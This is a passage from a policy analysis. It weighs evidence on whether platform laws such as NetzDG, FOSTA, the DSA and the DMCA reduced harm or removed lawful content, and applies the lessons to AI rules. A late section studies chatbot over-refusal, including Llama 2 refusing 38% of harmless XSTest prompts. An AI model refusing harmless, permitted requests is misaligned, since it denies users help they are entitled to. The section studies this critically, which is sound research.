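| Legal reach | A broad duty of care covers new services. Against: major AI services fall outside it. | Broad wording spreads to lawful speech. Against: regulators confine it to illegal content. | Rules bind a few firms and miss the rest. Against: cases reach large, small and foreign firms alike. | Laws written for hosts miss private generation and copied models. Against: regulators reach both without new law. |

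## Whether platform laws reduced harmful content and harm

Germany's NetzDG offers the best evidence on whether the threat of fines reduces harm, because economists have compared people and places the law affected strongly with others it affected less. They found milder language about refugees on Twitter and somewhat fewer attacks on refugees. The evidence on other platform laws is weaker. For FOSTA it is mainly court records and surveys, and for the British and EU laws it is mostly figures on how quickly and how often companies act on reports.

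### Comparing German and Austrian Twitter

A fall in hateful posts after a law takes effect may have other causes. Far fewer refugees reached Germany after the EU struck a deal with Turkey in March 2016, so anger at them might have faded without any law. Economists often address this problem with difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that the law affects, then subtract the change in a similar group that it affects less or not at all. The result is the law's effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law.

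*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared Germany with Austria, which shares its language and had a similar far-right party, the FPÖ, but where NetzDG did not apply to what users saw. The March 2023 update covers 1,337 Twitter users who followed either the FPÖ or its German counterpart, the AfD. They wrote 160,474 tweets about migration and religion between July 2016 and June 2019, a period covering 18 months on either side of the law taking effect in January 2018. Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text offensive, gave each tweet scores from 0 to 100.

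The average toxicity score of the German tweets fell from 45.4 to 42.0 after the law took effect, while the score of the Austrian comparison group rose from 40.3 to 42.8, a relative improvement of 5.9 points for the German tweets. Much of that gap reflects changes in who was tweeting and when. Andres and Slivko therefore compared each user's tweets with that user's earlier ones and adjusted for the date, elections and terrorist attacks, which left an effect of about 2 points.

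They describe this as a 6 to 11% reduction in average hate intensity. Their main regressions support the lower end, since 2 points is about 5 or 6% of the average score for most of their measures. The 11% comes from a wider sample of 2.3 million tweets on all subjects, where 2 points is a larger share of a lower average score. They also counted the tweets that Perspective rated above 80. Identity attacks, which target people for belonging to a group, fell by 11%, or about one fewer per user every three months. Severely toxic tweets fell by 7%, and threats and insults did not clearly change.

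The result held up under several checks. German and Austrian scores moved in parallel before the law, and a test that assumed the law began a year early found no effect. The result did not change when the analysis dropped the six months before the law took effect, which included national elections in both countries, or when it matched each German user with a foreign user of similar habits. Tweets on other subjects did not become milder, which counts against a general change in how Germans used Twitter. The EU's voluntary hate-speech code had also applied in Austria since 2016, so the comparison rules out the code as an explanation.

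The checks cannot rule out an event that affected all the Austrians at once. The FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, two weeks before NetzDG's fines became possible, and its followers may have written more aggressively once their party held power. Much of the raw difference came from Austrian tweets getting worse, so such a shift would make the German law look more effective than it was.

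### Comparing Germans with one another

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) avoid that problem in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* by not using Austria. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for "refugee". They compared users who had posted the most offensive material, whom they expected the law to affect most, with everyone else.

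They defined those users in two ways. Among the quarter of users with the highest toxicity before the law, the average score fell by 19% relative to other users. Among AfD followers it fell by about 5%. The 19% figure is probably too high, because people picked for unusually toxic tweets in one period tend to write less toxic ones in the next, with or without a law. The estimate also grows as the cut-off becomes more extreme, but that would happen whether the law was working or the users were returning to normal. AfD followers were not picked for how toxic their tweets were in one period, so the 5% estimate is more reliable. It amounts to about 2 points on Perspective's scale, the same as in the Austrian comparison.

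The paper's estimate of the online effect changed more between drafts than its estimate of the effect on violence. The first draft, which the Centre for Economic Policy Research lists under Schwarz and Jiménez Durán (2022), reported an 8% fall in toxicity among AfD followers. The abstract of the next draft, by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023), reported 4%, and the latest draft reports 5%. The estimated fall in anti-refugee crime for each standard deviation of exposure was 0.8%, 0.9% and 1% in those three drafts.

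Both research teams could see only tweets that were still online when they collected them. A lower average score could mean that Twitter had deleted the worst tweets or that users had stopped writing them. Andres and Slivko think users had stopped writing them, because each user's typical tweet became milder, whereas deletion would mainly remove the most extreme ones. Twitter's reported removals under NetzDG also did not rise until 2019, after the scores had begun to fall. Jiménez Durán and colleagues think it is impossible to separate the two explanations. They point out that Twitter deleted at least 50,000 tweets in 2018, after almost half a million reports from users, and that each deletion may prevent angry replies.

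Users could also have moved their hateful posts to other platforms. NetzDG did not cover Telegram, a messaging service many German extremists used, until spring 2021. In the Austrian comparison, however, a smaller share of German users than of Austrian users stopped posting. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared estimated web traffic in 36 countries and found that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube gained about 8% more users in Germany than the pattern elsewhere would predict. Neither result rules out that some people stayed on Twitter while posting their worst material on Telegram.

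A lower score also does not mean that fewer posts broke the law, because Perspective measures offensiveness, while NetzDG concerned certain crimes. Jiménez Durán and colleagues illustrate the scale with two sentences that make almost the same demand. One calls for "refugee scum" to be removed from Germany and scores 92. The other calls for "these refugees" to get out and scores 84, and it expresses an opinion people may lawfully hold. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), Müller and Schwarz propose using language models to soften hateful posts in this way, which they say would distort debate less than deleting them.

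Civil society groups that work with victims of online hate, interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, thought that NetzDG had little effect on the amount or visibility of hate speech and that its reporting system failed the communities concerned. To report a tweet under the law, a user had to choose the section of the criminal code that it violated and acknowledge that a false report broke Twitter's rules. Slivko, in ZEW's *Legislation Effective Against Hate Speech on the Internet*, called this a risk for the person reporting and proposed a simpler procedure. The interviews are consistent with the statistics, because someone who receives twenty abusive messages a week would hardly notice a 5% change in their tone.

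### Attacks on refugees

Hate crime data are more direct evidence of harm. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a list of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019. Two German charities had compiled the list, taking about three-quarters of it from police data. Most of the incidents were attacks on refugee housing, and about 1,700 were assaults. The researchers assigned each incident to one of 4,466 towns and districts. They estimated the number of far-right Facebook users in each place by locating 34,389 people who had interacted with the AfD's page.

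If online hate leads to violence and NetzDG reduced online hate, attacks should have fallen most where many people followed the AfD online. In the study, attacks did fall more in those places, by about 1% relative to less exposed places for each standard deviation of exposure (a measure of how much places typically differ). Attacks had followed similar trends in more and less exposed towns until autumn 2017, when a gap opened that lasted through the remaining two years of data.

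This finding assumes that nothing else reduced attacks at the same time in towns with many AfD Facebook users. The effect persisted after controlling for the AfD's vote share, the share of residents on Facebook, broadband access and 19 other characteristics, including the number of refugees. It also persisted in separate tests that compared towns only with others in the same state, excluded the peak of violence in early 2016, dropped each town in turn, or measured exposure with Twitter followers instead. In the first draft, Schwarz and Jiménez Durán also found no change in thefts, robberies and drug offences, which online hate should not influence.

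One of their arguments is weaker than it looks because it depends on which controls the regression includes. They reason that any general calming of right-wing areas would have reduced attacks in places with many AfD voters, yet attacks there rose. Attacks did rise there in the latest version of the paper, which also controls for the votes of other parties, but they fell in the preferred regression of the 2022 draft. The main estimate hardly changes between the two versions.

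The timing also complicates the finding. Attacks in exposed towns dropped in the last quarter of 2017, when NetzDG was law but the government could not yet issue fines under it. In the 2022 draft, toxicity on Twitter fell significantly only in the next quarter, so attacks appeared to fall before toxicity did. The draft attributes this to Facebook, which at the end of 2017 was removing more than 80% of the hateful material reported to it, compared with 45% at Twitter. That may be right, but Facebook did not let the researchers collect its users' posts. The study therefore measures exposure to hate on Facebook and the change in hate on Twitter, and its conclusion relies on Facebook having changed too.

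Attacks with several perpetrators fell about twice as much as attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made it harder to organise violence online. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of perpetrators was known in only 9% of cases. In a large German household survey, social media users showed no sign of having become friendlier to refugees. If the law reduced violence, it probably did so by hampering people who already wanted to commit it.

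### What 1% means in an average town

The average town in the data had 0.14 incidents per quarter, or 0.56 a year. One percent of that is 0.0056 incidents a year, so a town with one standard deviation more exposure than its neighbour would avoid one incident about every 180 years. A standard deviation is small here, at about two AfD Facebook users per 10,000 inhabitants, compared with an average of three.

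The 1% figure is fragile, however. To handle the many towns with no incidents, the study transformed the number of incidents with a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers. The result can be read as a percentage only where the numbers are well above zero, and most towns had no incidents in most quarters. With plain counts instead, the study found 0.022 fewer incidents per town and quarter for each standard deviation, against an average of 0.19 before the law. That is a reduction of about 12%, or one incident per town every 11 years. Plain counts are also a weak basis for an estimate because a few big cities dominate them, and one place had 115 incidents in a single quarter. Both estimates show a reduction, but their sizes differ more than tenfold.

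Neither version gives a national total. The method compares towns, so it misses any effect the law had on all towns equally. A total requires assuming that the law had no effect in towns without AfD users and that its effect grows in proportion to exposure. The average town's exposure is roughly one and a half standard deviations above zero. On those assumptions, the 1% estimate would imply around 40 fewer incidents a year out of some 2,500, and the count version several hundred fewer.

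A separate national estimate compares Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a blend of 21 other countries' hate crime figures that matched the real one until 2017. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the blend. This figure covers violent hate crimes of every kind, so it is not directly comparable with the refugee figures. Lithuania makes up 55% of the blend, but removing it did not change the conclusion. Few countries without such a law showed a comparable drop under the same procedure, and German homicides did not diverge in this way. But this comparison cannot distinguish the effect of NetzDG from that of anything else that affected hate crime in Germany alone after 2017. The estimate is best taken as a sign that the law probably had some effect.

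### FOSTA and the movement of harm

Congress passed FOSTA to reduce sex trafficking by exposing websites to prosecution and lawsuits. Its effect is hard to isolate because federal authorities seized Backpage, the leading American site for sex advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed the law. Craigslist had closed its personal ads in March, after Congress passed the bill. A drop in advertisements that spring could be due to the seizure, the law, or fear of the law. FOSTA also applied to the whole country at once, so researchers have no unaffected state to use as a comparison, as they did with Austria for NetzDG.

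The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined FOSTA's results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). By March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new crime. They said that the law was still new and that older statutes had worked well. No victim had won damages under the provision. The office also reported that the market had scattered, with some sites moving abroad and more of the trade shifting to social media, dating and messaging services, which made it harder for police to gather tips and evidence. The report did not estimate whether trafficking had risen or fallen.

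*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed 98 sex workers who had found clients online. About 72% said that their income had become less stable after FOSTA and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The researchers recruited through sex workers' own networks and had no comparison group, so the percentages do not represent sex workers in general and cannot prove what caused the changes. The likely mechanism is that people who lost online advertising could no longer use it to check clients before meeting them, and so had to take more chances.

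Comparing FOSTA with NetzDG suggests that what happens to the activity matters as much as the fall in visible content. A person who writes a milder tweet has not moved the hateful version elsewhere, but an advertiser whose site closes still needs customers and will look for another channel. NetzDG also left the large platforms open and gave them a procedure to follow, whereas FOSTA gave companies no safe procedure, so closing a whole section was the cautious choice.

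### X's promises to Ofcom

The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act are harder to study than NetzDG. The DSA applied to very large services in every EU country at the same time, so no member state can serve as a comparison group. The Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties are less than two years old. The available figures mostly describe what companies do with reports.

EU monitoring of the hate-speech code, which is now part of the DSA system, found that platforms removed 60.6% of reported content in 2025. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) notes that the figure was about 64% in 2022, before the DSA's duties applied, and that swift removals had also become less common. The removal rate did not rise under the DSA, but it might have fallen further without the law because several platforms were cutting their moderation teams. There is no comparison group to test this.

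In Britain, Ofcom began checking in December 2025 how the biggest social networks handled reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. It reviewed evidence from charities and other specialist groups and concluded that such material persisted on some of the largest sites. X responded with public commitments, which Ofcom (2026) accepted on 15 May. X promised to review reports within 24 hours on average and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, both measured over three months. It also promised to block British access to accounts run by or for banned terrorist organisations, to consult experts on its reporting system, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

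If X reviewed 85% of reports in four hours, it could take almost six days on average to review the rest and still meet both targets. The targets also cover only reports made through X's dedicated British tool for illegal content. Most importantly, they measure how quickly X reviews reports, not whether it makes the right decisions, so a company that rejected every report within a minute would meet both.

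Ofcom announced the first results on 14 October 2026. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X's first quarterly report showed that the company had met the review targets. Ofcom remained seriously concerned about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content. It was also still investigating X separately over the chatbot Grok.

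Meeting the targets probably helped people whose reports had gone unanswered. Some organisations had told Ofcom that they did not know whether X received or acted on their reports. But the promise concerned speed, which does not show how many of X's decisions were correct, how much illegal material nobody reported, or whether fewer people were attacked. NetzDG had the same limitation. Its deadlines made companies answer complaints, but outside researchers had to score hundreds of thousands of tweets to learn whether users saw less hatred.

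The measures that regulators and researchers have used answer different questions, and a law can improve one without the others:

| Measure | Result under platform laws | How it can mislead | Counterpart for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of review | X met its 24- and 48-hour targets | Quick rejections count as successes | Hours taken to answer a request to remove a fake nude |
| Share of reports that lead to removal | 60.6% in the EU in 2025, about 64% in 2022 | It depends on what people report, and higher is worse if the reports are wrong | Share of valid requests met, including identical copies |
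| Amount of harmful content still visible | Toxicity about 5% lower among far-right users after NetzDG | Offensive language is not the same as illegal content, and some material moves elsewhere | How often a tool produces a banned image when testers ask for one |
| Harm to people | Fewer attacks on refugees in exposed German towns | Other causes are hard to exclude, and victims may not report | Victims found through surveys, police files and fraud losses |

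### What this implies for AI rules

The NetzDG results apply best to AI rules about content that other people can see, especially the US Take It Down Act. A modest reduction in fake nudes on the sites the Act covers is a reasonable expectation, but it deserves only moderate confidence because the German improvement seems to have come partly from users choosing milder words. A milder fake nude would not serve someone who wants to humiliate a former partner, so the Act will have to work through removal and its criminal penalty for publishing. A reduction in lasting harm is even less certain, because an image can spread through a school and hurt the victim in an afternoon, well within the 48 hours a site has to remove it.

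FOSTA is the better guide to the EU's ban on nudification tools, because both laws target a service that people deliberately seek out. Owners of large general-purpose chatbots will probably stop them from producing such images, since these companies have much to lose and can change the model. Operators of dedicated apps have a stronger reason to move to hosts outside Europe, and their customers have a reason to follow. The comparison is imperfect because FOSTA relied on prosecutors who seldom used it, while the EU ban lets regulators order products off the market. App stores and payment companies could also make the remaining tools harder to reach.

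The platform studies are almost no help in predicting how SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act's duties on powerful models will affect hidden misuse such as cyberattacks. Researchers could study NetzDG because tweets are public, but chatbot conversations are private, and the victim of a cyberattack does not know which tool helped to make it. The sign that NetzDG hampered group violence does not carry over either, because a hacker working with a chatbot does not need to recruit strangers in public. The experience with FOSTA does suggest that if a developer's controls push attackers towards open-weight models on their own computers, the developer will record less misuse while police lose a source of evidence.

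Better measurement could settle some of this fairly soon. The nudification ban applies in the EU but not in neighbouring Switzerland, which allows a comparison like the one between Germany and Austria. Researchers could check whether visits to nudification sites fell more in the EU, using the kind of web traffic estimates that Jiménez Durán and colleagues used. They could also send the same test requests from both places every month, with the consent of the people pictured. For the Take It Down Act, the useful figures are how often a removed image reappears and what share of teenagers say in anonymous surveys that somebody made a fake nude of them. The number of removal requests would be a poor measure, because it may rise just because more people learn about the law.

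To study hidden misuse, researchers could compare types of crime rather than states. Developers usually sell the same model across the whole United States, so comparing California with a state that has no such law would not show the law's effect. If the rules work, crimes that AI makes much easier, such as targeted phishing, should grow more slowly than crimes it barely affects, such as the theft of bank cards from letterboxes. That comparison needs records of victims' losses by method and, where investigators can find out, of which AI tool the attacker used. It also needs independent testers who try the same attack requests on each new model, and outside reviewers who read a random sample of conversations under strict confidentiality to estimate how much misuse the company missed. Incident reports alone are not enough, because a rise in them could mean more attacks or better detection.

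## Whether platform laws removed lawful content

American copyright law has led hosts to remove a good deal of lawful material. There is less evidence that Germany's NetzDG did so, because platforms rejected most complaints and outsiders could not check the posts they deleted. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), companies record billions of moderation decisions but attribute nearly all of them to their own rules, so it is unclear how many the law caused. A simple model of a company's choice helps explain these results and also applies to AI developers.

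### The removal threshold

Suppose a moderator thinks that a reported post is illegal with probability p. If the company keeps an illegal post, it can expect a penalty F. If it deletes a lawful one, it loses V, the value of that post to the business, including advertising income and the writer's goodwill. On average, keeping the post costs pF and deleting it costs (1 − p)V. The company therefore deletes when

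pF > (1 − p)V, which rearranges to p > V/(V + F).

The removal threshold is V/(V + F). With V = 1 and F = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the company deletes any post that it thinks is more than 10% likely to be illegal. If F rises to 99, the threshold falls to 1%, and the company deletes all posts just above that line even though about 99 in 100 of them are lawful.

F is the penalty the company expects, which can be far below the statutory maximum. Suppose the nominal penalty is 99, but the authorities detect only one illegal post in eleven. F is then 9, and the threshold is back at 10%. If the authorities also collect only half of what they impose, F drops to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%.

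NetzDG reduced F in another way, by punishing systematic failure rather than single mistakes. Twitter received roughly 250,000 complaints in half a year. If it had seen a 2% chance of the maximum €50 million fine in that time, its expected cost would have been €1 million, or €4 per complaint. That is still more than most posts earn, but much less frightening than €50 million.

The formula also shows why companies spend so little on checking posts. Without a check, the company's expected loss is pF or (1 − p)V, whichever is smaller, which never exceeds V. A company that cares only about its own losses will therefore never pay more to investigate a post than the post is worth to it. An ordinary comment may be worth less to the company than a minute of a moderator's time costs.

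An AI developer deciding whether to refuse a request faces a similar choice. Here p is the chance that the answer would break the law, F is the expected penalty for answering, and V is the value of serving a legitimate user. Suppose someone asks an image tool to put a swimsuit on a photograph of a woman, and the developer estimates a 5% chance that she has not agreed. If F = 9, the developer makes the image. If F = 99, it refuses, and across similar requests it turns away an average of 19 legitimate users for each illegitimate one.

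The inputs differ for an AI developer, however. V may be higher than for a social network, because a paying customer sees the refusal at once and can try a competitor, while a person whose post disappears usually stays where their friends are. F may be lower for text that only the user sees than for an image that circulates and that police can trace. A developer can also leave out a dangerous detail or ask for proof of consent, so the formula probably overstates the pressure to refuse outright.

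### Wrongful copyright notices

Researchers know more about wrongful removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) than under other platform laws, because Google and some other companies send the notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of the 108 million requests that Lumen received over six months, most of them about Google's web search. Law graduates at Berkeley reviewed the sample by hand and recorded the problems they found.

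Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. About one in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which implies some 4.5 million such requests in the whole set. In another 15%, the sender may not have properly identified the work or the copy. One in 14 may have targeted fair use, which American law permits for purposes such as criticism and parody.

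A questionable notice may still target infringing material. A sender may describe a film badly but link to a pirated copy, and more than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent and file-search sites. Notices that linked to a page that didn't match the claimed work are better evidence of error, though such a page may infringe someone else's copyright.

The coders judged the notices, not Google's responses. Google acted on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, so it must have complied with most of the doubtful ones. The formula predicts this for a company that faces large damages over links that are each worth almost nothing to it.

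Removal requests sent by people were questionable more often than automated ones. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70% raised serious questions about their validity. One person sent 53% of the requests in that sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Excluding her requests, about 36% raised serious questions, which is still a higher share than in the automated sample.

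Critics attacked the study's funding and questioned how widely its findings applied. The researchers disclosed that Google had supported the study with a gift, and said that no funder saw the results before publication. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that the 30% figure describes notices sent mainly to Google, although the press had applied it to all piracy notices. That objection is fair, because most of the hosts that Urban and colleagues interviewed received few notices and had people read them.

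Other estimates vary with who sent the notices. Daphne Keller, who once handled removals at Google, compiled a list of such studies, published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021). A 2006 review of notices to Google found serious doubts about 31%. A 2018 study of requests to Google to remove 9,890 Israeli web addresses found that 66% of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringements and only 5% were probably wrong. Keller notes that many of these researchers had an interest in free expression, and she wants more data from rightsholders.

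Researchers can avoid having to judge doubtful cases by sending test notices, which are complaints about material they know is lawful. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a 19th-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained about it under another name. Seven providers took it down. An Oxford team did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, using one British and one American provider. The British provider removed it without question, but the American one first demanded the formal statements that the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury. These tests are small and old, but they show directly that some hosts removed lawful text on request.

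A larger and more recent test examined Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads against files that copyright owners supply. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, privately uploaded several thousand videos and found that the system wrongly flagged videos at a rate of 45% and missed infringing ones at the same rate. They blame YouTube's rules on who may use the system, which let in people who claim works they do not own. Fear of penalties alone cannot explain this result, because a company acting only on that fear would flag too much and miss little. Poor information produces both errors, and changing the size of the fine would not correct it.

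The largest companies now receive more notices than people can review. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025. Google removed 54% of the links and refused about 3%. Another 35% pointed to pages it had not yet indexed, which it blocked in advance. Most of the rest were duplicates. Google usually recognises a mistaken notice against Wikipedia or a government site, but a small blog has less protection. The largest sender, which works for book publishers, has a good record of accuracy because it targets only a few pirate libraries.

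Hosts under the same law can behave differently. Reddit removed 55% of the 465,803 items that copyright owners reported in the first half of 2026 (Van der Sar, *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*). In 2026 the US Supreme Court limited the liability of internet service providers for their customers' infringements (Law360, *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026*, 2026), and this change may soon test the formula. If hosts conclude that their own F has fallen too, the formula predicts that they will start to refuse more doubtful notices.

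Takedowns also affect what people post afterwards. In one study on Keller's list, nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets after a takedown request. In another, 1,296 people considered hypothetical takedowns, and 72% said they would be less likely to share even their own work. The second study is weaker evidence because it measured what people expected to do, not what they did. The researchers in the Twitter study had not yet checked which kinds of tweets declined.

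### Complaints under NetzDG

Companies rejected most complaints under NetzDG, according to their own reports, although free-expression groups had expected the law to cause the same mass removals. The figures below come from summaries by HIIG, the European Audiovisual Observatory, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (in *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*) and HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

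| Period | Platform | Complaints | Share removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2018 | Twitter | about 265,000 | about 11% |
| | YouTube | about 215,000 | 27% |
| | Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |
| July to December 2018 | Twitter | 256,462 | 9% |
| | YouTube | 250,957 | 22% |
| January to June 2022 | Twitter | 829,370 | 14% |
| | Facebook | 170,233 | 13% |
| | Instagram | 63,696 | 9% |

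These numbers are evidence against the idea that companies deleted whatever people reported. With a threshold of 1%, Twitter could have rejected nine in ten complaints only if nearly all of those had almost no merit. More likely, Twitter did not expect to be fined for a few errors, and many users reported posts merely because they disliked them.

But a low removal rate does not show that the removals were correct. A company might reject 90% of complaints, and most of the posts it deletes in response to the other 10% might still be lawful. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the first reports, concluded that the reports contained too little information to guide any revision of the law.

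Facebook received very few complaints in 2018 because its complaint form was long and hard to find. Twitter received about 150 times as many. The design of a form can affect the number of complaints more than the law itself does.

Moderators checked each post against the company's own rules as well as German law. According to the Counter Extremism Project, an organisation that campaigns against online extremism, a company that removed a post under its own rules could avoid the risk of severe liability under Germany's NetzDG. Many removals that the law prompted may therefore not have been counted as legal removals.

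The Future of Free Speech tried to measure the removal of lawful content directly in 2024. Its researchers collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, checked later which had disappeared, and had legal experts judge the missing ones against national law. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the missing comments were lawful, depending on platform and country, with the highest shares in Germany.

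These percentages do not measure NetzDG's effect. Platforms' own rules ban much lawful speech, so most deleted comments would be lawful even in a country with no such law. Comparing two snapshots also does not show whether the platform, the page's owner or the writer deleted a comment. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need comments coded the same way from Germany before 2018, or from Austria in the same years.

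### House rules and the DSA database

Under the DSA, online platforms must send their reasons for each removal or restriction to a public database. Between September 2023 and August 2025, the very large services entered about 33.2 billion decisions based on their own terms and 14.6 million based on illegality, so 99.96% of the total were based on their terms. Even for illegal or harmful speech, entries citing the services' terms outnumber those citing the law by more than 300 to one.

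Companies have practical reasons to remove posts under their own rules rather than under the law. A single policy can cover the whole world, whereas what is illegal depends on the law of each of the 27 EU member states. A company that calls a post illegal also admits that it knows about it, which can weaken its protection from liability.

This preference hides the law's effect. One company may widen its hate-speech policy because it fears a DSA fine, while another may have had the same policy for years because advertisers wanted it. Their database entries would look identical. The entries also leave out the post itself, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was lawful. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, counts removals under its guidelines separately from removals for illegality, and says staff review these reports by hand. Separate counts would be more informative if every company checked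 whether a post was illegal before applying its own rules.

According to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*, NetzDG stopped applying to YouTube on 25 August 2023 because the DSA took precedence from that date. The end of NetzDG therefore left no period without either law in which researchers could have tested whether removals fell.

Appeals provide better evidence of error. According to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems by late 2025, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The DSA also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

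Neither figure is an error rate. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so the share of mistakes among all decisions is probably much lower than 30%. But many people with a good case never appeal, so the successful appeals, about 0.15% of the decisions in the database, are best read as a rough minimum. Some appeals come from people whose reports the platform rejected, and these lead to a removal when they succeed. Under NetzDG, such users won about 8% of their appeals, according to HateAid's *Transparency reports*.

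Victims' groups have documented platforms leaving illegal content up. HateAid (2025) reported content that it considered illegal and found that platforms removed only about half of it, even after internal complaints and, in many cases, outside dispute proceedings. YouTube removed about a third. Platforms can delete too many lawful posts while leaving up too many illegal ones, as Content ID does with music.

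### What counts as over-removal

The Future of Free Speech and the platforms often mean different things by a mistaken removal. The Future of Free Speech is concerned with every lawful comment that is taken down, because large platforms now host much of public debate. A platform counts only the removals that misapply its own rules, and it can argue that it is as free as a newspaper to reject lawful material. Judging a statute requires counting only the removed lawful posts that would have stayed up without it.

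HateAid and similar groups add that lawful posts can still do harm. Griffin's *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* points out that Germany's main provision on incitement to hatred does not cover gender or sexuality, so much abuse of women falls outside it. Griffin also cites evidence that victims of hate speech withdraw from discussions and censor themselves. A law that removed some lawful posts might therefore leave more people speaking. But she warns that widely used moderation software removes a disproportionate amount of speech from marginalised groups, and that some users report victims maliciously. The same groups can therefore be harmed both when abuse stays up and when lawful posts are removed.

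The amount of lawful content removed because of a law matters most for predicting the effects of AI rules, but no public dataset measures it. Copyright data come closest, because most removals start with a notice and the law gives hosts a reason to comply. For hate speech, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that NetzDG did not make companies delete most of what people reported.

### Over-refusal in AI models

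Chatbots refused harmless requests before any of the AI misuse rules applied. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38% of them outright, though no AI law threatened Meta with a fine for answering. The model misjudged p, as a poor moderator would, by treating safe questions as dangerous.

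Developers have since reduced such errors, mostly for commercial reasons. In 2025 the Future of Free Speech measured a fall in outright refusals, and Anthropic reported refusal rates well below 1% on harmless requests for its 2025 models. Refusal rates from different tests are not comparable. XSTest is designed to provoke refusals, so its rates are higher than ordinary users would see, while a company chooses the requests for its own test and may choose easy ones. Neither kind of test is good at detecting answers that are vaguer than they should be.

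Justin Cui and colleagues compared 32 models on OR-Bench, a larger test they built, and found that models that rejected more harmful requests generally rejected more harmless ones too. In terms of the formula, a developer can lower its threshold and refuse more of everything, or it can improve its estimate of p, which reduces both harmful answers and needless refusals. A fine encourages both responses, but a company will probably lower the threshold first, because that takes an afternoon and building a better classifier takes months.

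All these measurements predate the Commission's power to fine model developers, so they cannot show its effect. It is also hard to tell whether a law caused a refusal, because a chatbot refuses requests under its developer's usage policy whether or not a law prompted that policy. Differences between countries are one of the few clues. X blocked some Grok prompts only in certain countries, which points to those countries' laws and regulators, because X would have no purely commercial reason to limit the block by country. Testing whether the block also stopped lawful images requires requests for images of people who have consented.

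The EU's ban on nudification tools allows a cleaner test. The comparison between the EU and Switzerland suggested earlier could include lawful requests, based on uses that the ban's preamble permits. If refusals of these requests rise only inside the EU, the ban is the likely cause. The comparison wouldn't work for companies that apply one policy worldwide, and the best substitute would then be to test the same model before and after the ban.

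### Safeguards, and the AI rules that have them

Counter-notices, the DMCA's main protection for users, have failed almost completely. Urban and colleagues found none in their samples, and the hosts they interviewed called the procedure impractical. In the survey on hypothetical takedowns, only 34% of respondents said they would contest a removal they believed was wrong. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing to do so.

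Simpler appeals do better. In a French government survey from 2020, 58% of people whose upload a platform had blocked contested the latest decision, and 56% of those won. On YouTube, recipients disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims in 2024, but over 65% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders usually won because the claimant gave up or did not answer in time. Appeals thus correct many of the errors that people contest but leave almost all uncontested errors in place.

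Meta's appeals system shows how a company can formally meet a duty while giving users little. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. Meta offered commitments, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission announced that it had made them binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to comply. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) lists the changes. Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks, down from 11 to 20, and people will choose from common categories instead of writing a legal explanation.

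The settlement's reporting and appeals provisions may have opposite effects on lawful content. Easier reporting will bring more notices, as the gap between Facebook and Twitter under NetzDG suggests, and some of the extra notices will be wrong. The appeals provisions set no deadline for reversing a mistake and do not require a person to look at the new evidence. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that unjustified account bans are a large problem on Meta's services, possibly because Meta also automates its handling of complaints. The group Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 cases of online censorship in Europe this year, more than 360 of them in the EU, and wants Meta to explain who will read the attachments. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case does not mean that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting.

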